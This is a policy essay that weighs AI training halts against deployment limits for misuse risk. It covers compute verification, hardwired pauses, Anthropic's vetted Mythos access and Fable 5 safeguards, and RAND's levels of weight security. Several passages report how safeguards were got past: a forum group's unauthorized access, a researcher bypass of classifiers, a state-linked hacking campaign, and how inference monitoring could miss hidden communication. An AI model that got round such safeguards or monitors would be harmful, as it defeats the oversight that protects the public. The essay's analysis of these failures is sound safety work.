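The main reply is that an agreement meant to prevent loss of control should use a trigger based on that risk. Otherwise developers could avoid the trigger without reducing the danger. For example, a company might leave virology papers out of its training data. If that worked, the model would pass the bioweapons test while its general ability grew as before, and an agreement with only a misuse trigger would let training continue. A misuse result is a good reason to test urgently for loss of control, but it would justify a halt by itself only if those tests were unavailable or couldn't be trusted, which may well be the case today.

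### What inspectors can count

An agreement between rival states needs a way for each to verify the other's compliance, and a large training run is hard to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

Inspectors could also track the chips from the factory. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to the paper, building a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips is currently infeasible.

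Safeguards are much harder for a foreign government to inspect. It would have to examine the company's filters, accounts and perhaps its customers' conversations, and the company could change the filters the next day or run another copy of the model without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes halting training before anyone has trained a dangerous system. It argues that once running a model can cause catastrophic harm, governments must control its use as well as further training, and that controlling use requires more invasive measures.

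That is a strong argument for acting early, but it doesn't make a training halt the right remedy for a model that already exists. Confirming that nobody is training a successor doesn't show whether the current model is helping someone make a poison. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists preventing misuse as a reason to restrict inference (running a trained model). It adds that measures aimed at training become less relevant once dangerous systems exist.

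Counting chips can show whether a country has kept to a cap on computing power, but not whether a model has met a misuse trigger. To start a halt because a model can help make a pathogen, governments would have to agree on the test result, and for that they would need access to the model or trust in whoever tested it. The trigger would therefore have the same inspection problem that makes safeguards unattractive. The verification argument works better for caps than for any kind of capability trigger.

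Even a cap is hard to verify if the chips stay switched on. Training and inference use the same hardware, and reinforcement learning involves running the model constantly to see how well it does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three ways to be confident that checks on inference would substantially slow training. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of all computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs until less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden communication remained. The post reports no known prototype that met any of these standards.

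Controls inside the chip are not ready either. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that such enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals.

If governments don't trust the monitoring, they could power the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models. A halt that is easy to verify may therefore be much more expensive than one that stops only training.

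Verification may also get harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause during which countries keep adding computing power. A country that starts training in secret late in the pause would need less time to reach the frozen frontier than if it had started at the beginning. If progress depended on computing power alone, doubling the country's chips would roughly halve that time.

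### One remedy for every danger

A training halt may look more attractive if misuse is only one of several dangers it reduces. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about uncontrollable AI, make this case. They worry that future models will put many people out of work, provoke wars between states that fear falling behind, and help governments oppress their citizens. The halt they propose would delay these harms, along with new help for hackers and makers of biological weapons.

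Scher and colleagues write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", and they list misuse among the other risks it would help with. They think humanity could probably survive the dangers of AI used as a tool, but not an AI that takes power permanently. They therefore present misuse as a reason for people who don't share their main fear to support a halt.

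The agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts training before any capability trigger is met. It prohibits training with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and developers can't reliably predict when an ability will appear.

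To enforce the cap, the agreement bans groups of more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, two years into the agreement, the same sixteen chips could produce an equally capable model in under three months. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which makes it far more intrusive than a cap alone.

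A halt could also give defenders time. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them all. If training stopped, defenders could keep repairing software with today's models without facing stronger attackers each year. This is probably the best argument for halting training in response to misuse, and it is strongest where defenders can eventually catch up. For biological weapons, Scher and colleagues suspect that defence may remain too difficult to be feasible, so a halt would mainly keep the attackers' tools from improving.

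Scher and colleagues acknowledge in MIRI's proposal that a halt has large drawbacks. It gives up beneficial AI and America's technological lead, and it imposes losses on industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative may be extinction. Someone worried only about misuse would have to ask whether deployment limits could achieve much of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. They would have more reason to choose a halt if they expected the limits to fail, thieves to take the weights, or other developers to catch up soon.

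The LessWrong post *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for a halt because of misuse. Since nobody can recall stolen or published weights, it proposes controlling the hardware instead.

Some halts could even give more people access to existing models. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside users. That would prevent stronger models from appearing, including inside the company. But a company whose newest model had just met a misuse trigger would have more chips available to serve models to the public. Keeping that model away from people who would misuse it would require a separate deployment limit.

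Drafters also have to decide how a halt ends. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely lack a structured process for reopening. MIRI's proposal does suggest conditions, but they include years of success in alignment research as well as strong controls on misuse and proliferation. A halt triggered by bioweapons risk could therefore continue long after developers had solved that problem.

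### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause, which would stop training through chip design. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These can run existing models quickly but restrict some of the operations that training needs. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and a co-author, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also set up the chips to run only approved models that had passed safety standards.

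Governments would meanwhile register the older chips, verify that nobody trained with them, and retire them as inference-only chips replaced them. This would largely solve the problem of computing power growing during a pause, because the new chips wouldn't help a cheater much. The pause could last about ten years, though Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint that the exact length depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work.

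Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, reports the team's estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. That may be enough to prevent frontier training. If the world had ten million such chips, up to 10,000 would stay hidden, a tenth of the number Fithian estimates for Astra. A cheater who gathered all of them would need roughly three to five years to repeat the Astra run with the same methods. The pause offers less protection against someone training a small model for one dangerous task, because that would take far fewer chips.

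Simple versions of these chips already exist. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto company Taalas with the weights of one of Meta's smaller Llama models built permanently into its circuits. It cannot run a different base model, but it supports small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so fixed weights don't guarantee that the model will keep refusing dangerous requests.

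The political case for this pause rests partly on misuse. Krueger argues that politicians must act because of a growing cybersecurity crisis, which experts warn could be followed by a similar one in biosecurity. Holliday thinks policymakers might consider a pause much more reasonable if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. But the plan keeps existing models in use so that countries can continue to earn money from them, which means attackers would also keep the tools they already had.

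The approval process could change that, because requiring approval to run a model is itself a deployment limit. Suppose a regulator must decide whether chips may run a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If the regulator approves it, the safeguards have to stop the amateur. If not, nobody can run it on the new chips, even with a downloaded or stolen copy of the weights. That would be a stronger limit than any company can impose on an open-weight model today, although people could still use older hardware until it was retired. The plan would thus reduce misuse by preventing the training of stronger models and controlling the use of existing ones.

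Both parts depend on the United States and China agreeing, at least for the full ten years. The paper also warns that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a better model to compete with them. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

### Pacing tied to automated AI research

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a much narrower trigger in August 2026. It was responding to an open letter in which, according to *The Law of Stop*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The proposal, by Fist and colleagues, would first set a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded it, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from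 the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

Weapons and cyber skills don't trigger this response, which stops short of a complete halt. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that even this much pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that meet five criteria. A policy should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Its costs should be low even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

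A general training halt does badly on most of these criteria. It would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and it would be expensive if the danger never appeared. If only the careful developers halted, they would fall behind the others. An international halt could avoid that problem, but it would need an authority with extensive powers over chips and research.

The second criterion, however, counts against deployment limits, because withholding a model slows the spread of existing AI and halting training alone does not. Someone who cares most about getting useful AI to the public quickly might therefore prefer a brief training halt to a long delay in release, even if the original worry was misuse. That preference makes sense only if the released model's safeguards work well.

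## How well deployment limits have held so far

The fullest record of how deployment limits have held comes from the Anthropic models that are best at hacking. Since April 2026, the company has tried vetted access and a public version with heavier safeguards. The US government has also forced it to switch both off for more than two weeks.

### Vetted access to Mythos Preview

The cybersecurity partners who received Mythos Preview belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. On the day of the announcement, software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before this ability became common.

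About 50 organisations took part at first. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but several other partners reported a similar increase.

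Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to the software's maintainers, who had patched only 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

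Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it until someone fixes it, so a limit that gives defenders a head start helps only to the extent that they repair flaws before the head start ends.

Outsiders got past the limit within weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online forum reached the model through a system that Anthropic reserved for its vendors. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of the intrusion. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access. The group had used the model continuously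 since its release, but not for cyberattacks. Whether it carried out attacks therefore depended on its members' intentions, which vetting should have checked before they got access.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so leaving them out would have been risky too.

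Every new partner brings staff, contractors and accounts that an attacker could exploit. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users, a developer would have to assume that some attackers had access and rely mainly on other safeguards.

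### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. The two share the same underlying model. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a Fable 5 user asks about certain risky topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists Mythos 5's users as the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

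Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cyber work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. With this safety margin, someone who narrowly gets past the classifiers should mostly reach harmless material, such as routine debugging advice, rather than instructions for an attack. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and analyses past use for signs of misuse.

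The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lets the public use most of a strong model's abilities without waiting for safeguards that would make all of them safe to offer. But both versions share one model, so anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, however strictly Mythos 5 users are vetted.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later versions. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

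OpenAI was concerned about the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, so it similarly released the model but restricted its cyber features. Limiting one field has little effect on most users, but it works only if the safeguards can distinguish attacks from ordinary security work. This is difficult because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

### Who suspended Fable 5, and why

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw both new models. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from the models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living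 in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, although the government had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind and notes that a US official confirmed it.

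In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

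Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including some from other developers, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. The controls had lasted 18 days, and users got the models back on 1 July.

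The episode supports the claim that a deployment limit can take effect and end quickly, at least when the model runs on its developer's servers. It also shows that a limit can be blunt. The security teams using Mythos 5 lost their best tool for finding flaws for two weeks because of a problem with a different product. If Anthropic's tests are right, people could still get the kind of help described in the Amazon report from several other models.

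| Case | Trigger | Limit | Duration | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About 50 vetted organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks until a public model of the same class | Over 10,000 serious flaws found; outsiders gained access |
| Fable 5 | Same | Public access with strong safeguards | From 9 June 2026, apart from the suspension | A bypass that Anthropic considers minor |
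| Mythos 5 | Same | Vetted users, fewer safeguards | From 9 June 2026; still vetted in version 5.1 | Defenders lost access during the suspension |
| Suspension | Report of a bypass | No foreign nationals; in practice, no users | 18 days | New safeguards, then access restored |

### The order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They must also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. This trigger covers only cyber misuse, so a model would not meet it just because it could help someone make a pathogen.

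The response is voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two may choose those partners together. Officials could use that time to test the model or start repairing government systems, but the order does not let them block the release. It also explicitly creates no authority to require licenses for AI development or release.

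A developer can also ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold, so the government might learn of a dangerous ability while training continues. Even then, the order's only remedy concerns who gets the model and when, which is consistent with the mismatch claim.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Someone who doubts the result would have to trust the agency or the developer.

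Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order over concerns that it might make American AI companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Amodei thought the final order did too little and wanted mandatory testing to cover more than cyber dangers, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

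Other parts of the order address the slow repairs that Glasswing encountered. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations have much to lose from an attack but might struggle to pass a company's vetting on their own.

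The voluntary framework was not due until August, so it could not have guided the government's response to the Fable 5 bypass in June. The suspension was compulsory and took effect immediately, without any published threshold. Developers who cooperate with the voluntary framework can't assume the government will rely on it alone.

### What the safeguard figures measure

Users can still defeat safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it examined. But doing so had become harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

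After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, not to misuse in general. Even with a 99% block rate, a determined user may still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

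The reply is that the classifier does not work alone, since a hundred suspicious requests also give the developer a hundred chances to notice the account and ban it. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also watches closely for universal bypasses, which unlock a wide range of dangerous help. At the end of June it knew of none for Fable 5, though expert testers were still looking.

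Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment is useful support from outside the company, but it does not show what share of real attackers would fail.

The safeguards also burden harmless users. At the launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and most of those interventions probably involved harmless requests. Suppose one session in 10,000 came from someone planning an attack. If the safeguards intervened in 5% of sessions and caught every attacker, 499 of every 500 interventions would affect harmless users.

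The new classifier made this worse by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1, so the launch figure may no longer match what users experience.

Safeguards also cost money and reduce customers' privacy. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. Forrester notes that customers had to let the company keep all their traffic for 30 days. Stored traffic helps investigators find patterns of misuse, but a hospital or bank may not want another company to hold its confidential data.

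### Misuse of a model already on release

Attackers have misused publicly available models despite their safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about thirty organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

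The safeguards failed to prevent this attack, but monitoring helped to end it. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, where access limits don't apply, Anthropic would have had no accounts to watch or ban. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can therefore limit the damage even when its refusals and filters fail, if it notices the misuse in time.

### False accounts, commercial pressure and refused researchers

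Monitoring works less well when the attacker looks like a legitimate customer. Someone with a stolen account inherits its owner's history and permissions, and a false account may look ordinary until the attack begins. The Fable 5 suspension showed how little a developer may know about its users, since Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview showed that the problem also affects small vetted programmes.

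A developer could check identities more strictly as the available help becomes more dangerous. Most people could get help with a spreadsheet without proving who they are, but someone who wants to test attacks on power-grid software would have to prove it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already lets security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. Such checks should stop many criminals, but they are less likely to stop a state, which could set up a real security company to pass them.

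Commercial pressure gives developers a reason to decide that their safeguards are ready. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed for general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also pointed out how fast this changed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic finished the safeguards in a few days or decided that weaker ones were enough.

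Anthropic can reply that it had put many more people on the problem and that Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. It has also accepted losses since then. For example, it announced its November hold on some releases less than two weeks after its stock market debut. But Scripps News describes continuing pressure to meet Wall Street's expectations. A company that decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough will always face this conflict, so Amodei's call for mandatory outside testing matters for deployment limits as well as training halts.

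Stricter safeguards hurt honest researchers. A programmer who wants to know whether a hospital's software has a certain flaw may ask the same question as a criminal. If the model refuses, the repair takes longer, and the criminal may still get the answer from another model. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could suffer most, because they may lack the institutional backing that makes vetting easy.

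One reply is that a Fable 5 user whose request is blocked still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so many refusals mean weaker help rather than none. Publicly available models are also useful for defence. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for business customers, companies used the older Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they worked faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. Many defenders may therefore gain more from extra help with repairs than from access to the strongest model.

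### Evidence that a limit has failed

The limit on Mythos Preview failed as an access control in April, when people outside the vetted programme were able to use the model. An access control fails once any unapproved person gets access, even if that person does no harm. Whether the limit also failed to contain misuse is a separate question, and there is no public evidence that these users attacked anyone.

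For a public model, a single successful bypass reveals much less. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack the bypass helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into a real attack
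- how easily other people can find or obtain it

The first criterion is close to uplift. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass scores low on it, because weaker models could do the same work. The second and fourth criteria help show whether a failure would let through a few skilled people or almost everyone who tried. A bypass that worked for many attacks and spread online would be strong evidence that the safeguards had failed, even if nobody had yet found a victim.

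The clearest evidence that deployment limits had failed would be a serious attack that investigators traced to the restricted model and that the attackers could not have carried out with other tools. A general rise in cyberattacks would be much weaker evidence, because attackers might be using a rival's model or putting more effort into using the same tools as before. An absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that the limits have held, because developers can't count the attempts they don't notice.

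Covert tests could help fill that gap. A developer or regulator could hire skilled testers to pose as ordinary customers, try to get dangerous help, and record how many succeed before the company stops them. If all 100 testers failed, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below about 3%. In the earlier example, releasing a stronger model becomes worse than halting training at 3.3%, so even a perfect result in a test of that size would barely settle the choice between the two remedies. Real attackers may also be more skilled or patient than the testers.

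## Whether the risk of stolen model weights calls for a training halt

The strongest objection to relying on deployment limits instead of a training halt is that someone could steal the model weights. Refusals, filters and account checks affect only people who reach a model through its developer. A thief can run a copy elsewhere, where the developer can't monitor it or ban anyone, and can train it further until it stops refusing. A company could therefore withhold a model from every customer and still lose control over who uses it.

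In the earlier example, safeguards stopped 90% of 1,000 would-be attackers, which left one extra attack. If a thief published the weights and the same people used them, nothing would filter their requests, and we would expect ten extra attacks. A thief who kept the weights private would help far fewer people, but anyone able to steal them would probably be a more capable attacker than average.

Theft also spares the attacker the cost of training, the most expensive part of building a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than one cent per thousand words. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a lone amateur might struggle to run a stolen copy, but a criminal group could probably rent the hardware.

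### What a halt does about weights in storage

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, discusses theft as part of a broader criticism of testing models only before release. Such testing works for cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger customers, but a powerful model can endanger the public before it has any customers. METR notes that society requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before they deploy anything, and it wants the same for developers of models that could help build advanced bioweapons or automate AI research.

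METR's most important point for a training halt is that training is much less reversible than release or internal use. A company can end misuse through its public interface by withdrawing the model from it, and can end the risks from internal use by no longer using the model internally. But if the company stops training, the weights it has already made still exist, and someone could steal them.

The risk of theft is a good reason not to create dangerous weights until the developer can protect them. Once a misuse trigger has shown that such weights exist, though, this risk is a poor reason to halt training, because the halt leaves them in storage with the same protection as before. The halt may even make them more attractive to steal. While developers keep training, a stolen model falls behind the best ones within months, but during a long halt it would stay near the frontier.

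Karnofsky's advice that a developer without adequate protection should not keep the model implies that deleting the weights would remove the danger, but this works only if the developer finds every copy before a thief finds one. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways an organisation can lose its weights. A company would also be reluctant to destroy a model that was very expensive to train, especially if it expected to have good security a few months later.

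### A year in storage

Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing a company's model weights in any given month, independently of other months. The chance of a theft within a year is then 1 − 0.98^12, or 21.5%. If better security cut the monthly chance to 0.5%, the yearly chance would fall to 5.8%.

A training halt by itself leaves the existing model's risk at 21.5%, but it ensures that no stronger model is stored alongside it. To compare the two benefits, we can count the harm from a stolen copy of the existing model as 1 and from a stolen successor as 3. We also assume that the successor would be in storage all year and that a thief who got in would take the stronger model.

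| | Old security (2% a month) | Better security (0.5% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft within a year | 21.5% | 5.8% |
| Expected harm with a halt | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Expected harm without a halt | 0.65 | 0.18 |

On these invented figures, better security without a halt (0.18) is slightly safer than a halt without better security (0.22). That ranking reverses if a stolen successor would do more than about 3.7 times as much harm as the existing model. Someone who expects each generation of models to be far more dangerous than the last has a reason to prefer the halt even if security improves a great deal, though doing both is safest in every case.

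A longer halt also gives thieves more time to steal the existing model. If security stayed at the old level during a five-year halt, the chance of the model being stolen at some point would be about 70%. Defenders could spend those years preparing for what the model can do, but a halt without better security will probably not prevent the theft.

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the monthly chance of theft stays constant. A company may keep out all ordinary criminals and still have little chance of stopping a foreign intelligence service. A more capable model also gives that service a stronger reason to try, so the monthly risk could rise when the successor arrives. The developer has to decide which thieves it expects before it can estimate the benefit of better security.

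### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It then set five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products and basic access controls |
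| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Industry best practice throughout the company; weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
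| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND writes that a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but for SL5, the highest level, it writes only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

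A company can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more in another. Excellent software security won't protect the weights if an employee accepts a bribe or the company forgets about a second copy of them. RAND therefore advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, unless they need to reach a high level within a few years and have to start the slow parts early.

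RAND's levels also help answer Meta's argument that tightly restricting access to weights is incompatible with developing the model. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggests that companies can considerably ease the conflict between security and development by letting researchers work with the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. A large team could then keep developing the model, though few of its members would be able to steal the weights.

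Misuse triggers can call for different levels of weight security. The states most capable of stealing a model already have weapons scientists, so help with a simple pathogen would add little to what they can do. An amateur would gain much more but could hardly break into a well-defended company. State theft would therefore raise the risk of amateur biological attacks mainly if the state published, sold or lost the weights. A state could use a model's hacking ability at once, however. This supports Karnofsky's view that weights need stronger protection where states are the likely attackers.

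### What the highest level would require

The fullest description of SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with government specialists and security staff from AI companies. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with state backing, a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge.

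Against such an attacker, the draft would have the developer disconnect its research network from all outside networks. The developer would keep the weights in smaller, more tightly controlled areas of that network, each within a single building, where only approved and signed code could run. Staff would need the strictest level of vetting to enter the secure zone unescorted, and two people would always have to be present.

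A physical limit on how fast data can leave those areas would be a last defence. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries one megabit per second. Copying them would take about six months, even for someone who had defeated every other protection, and the security team would have that long to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits too. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, and others thought the opposite on both counts.

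Companies can't build all of this today. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't plan for physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so a developer who waits until a misuse trigger to ask for them would be far too late. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

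SL5 would also severely limit deployment. RAND exempts models in public use from complete isolation, because customers normally reach them over the internet, but concludes that more research is needed before a company could serve the public at SL5. It does not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A developer required to hold a model at SL5 today would therefore have to keep it from the public, even if its refusals and filters worked.

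### Where leading developers stand

AI companies do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. If the guess is right, most leading developers had defences against opportunistic hackers but were still building adequate defences against their own employees.

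One informal guess is thin evidence, and it may predate security work such as Anthropic's restricted computing clusters. The evidence about SL5, the top level, is stronger. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force still hoped only that by 2028 or 2029 companies would be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is therefore very unlikely that any developer has reached SL5.

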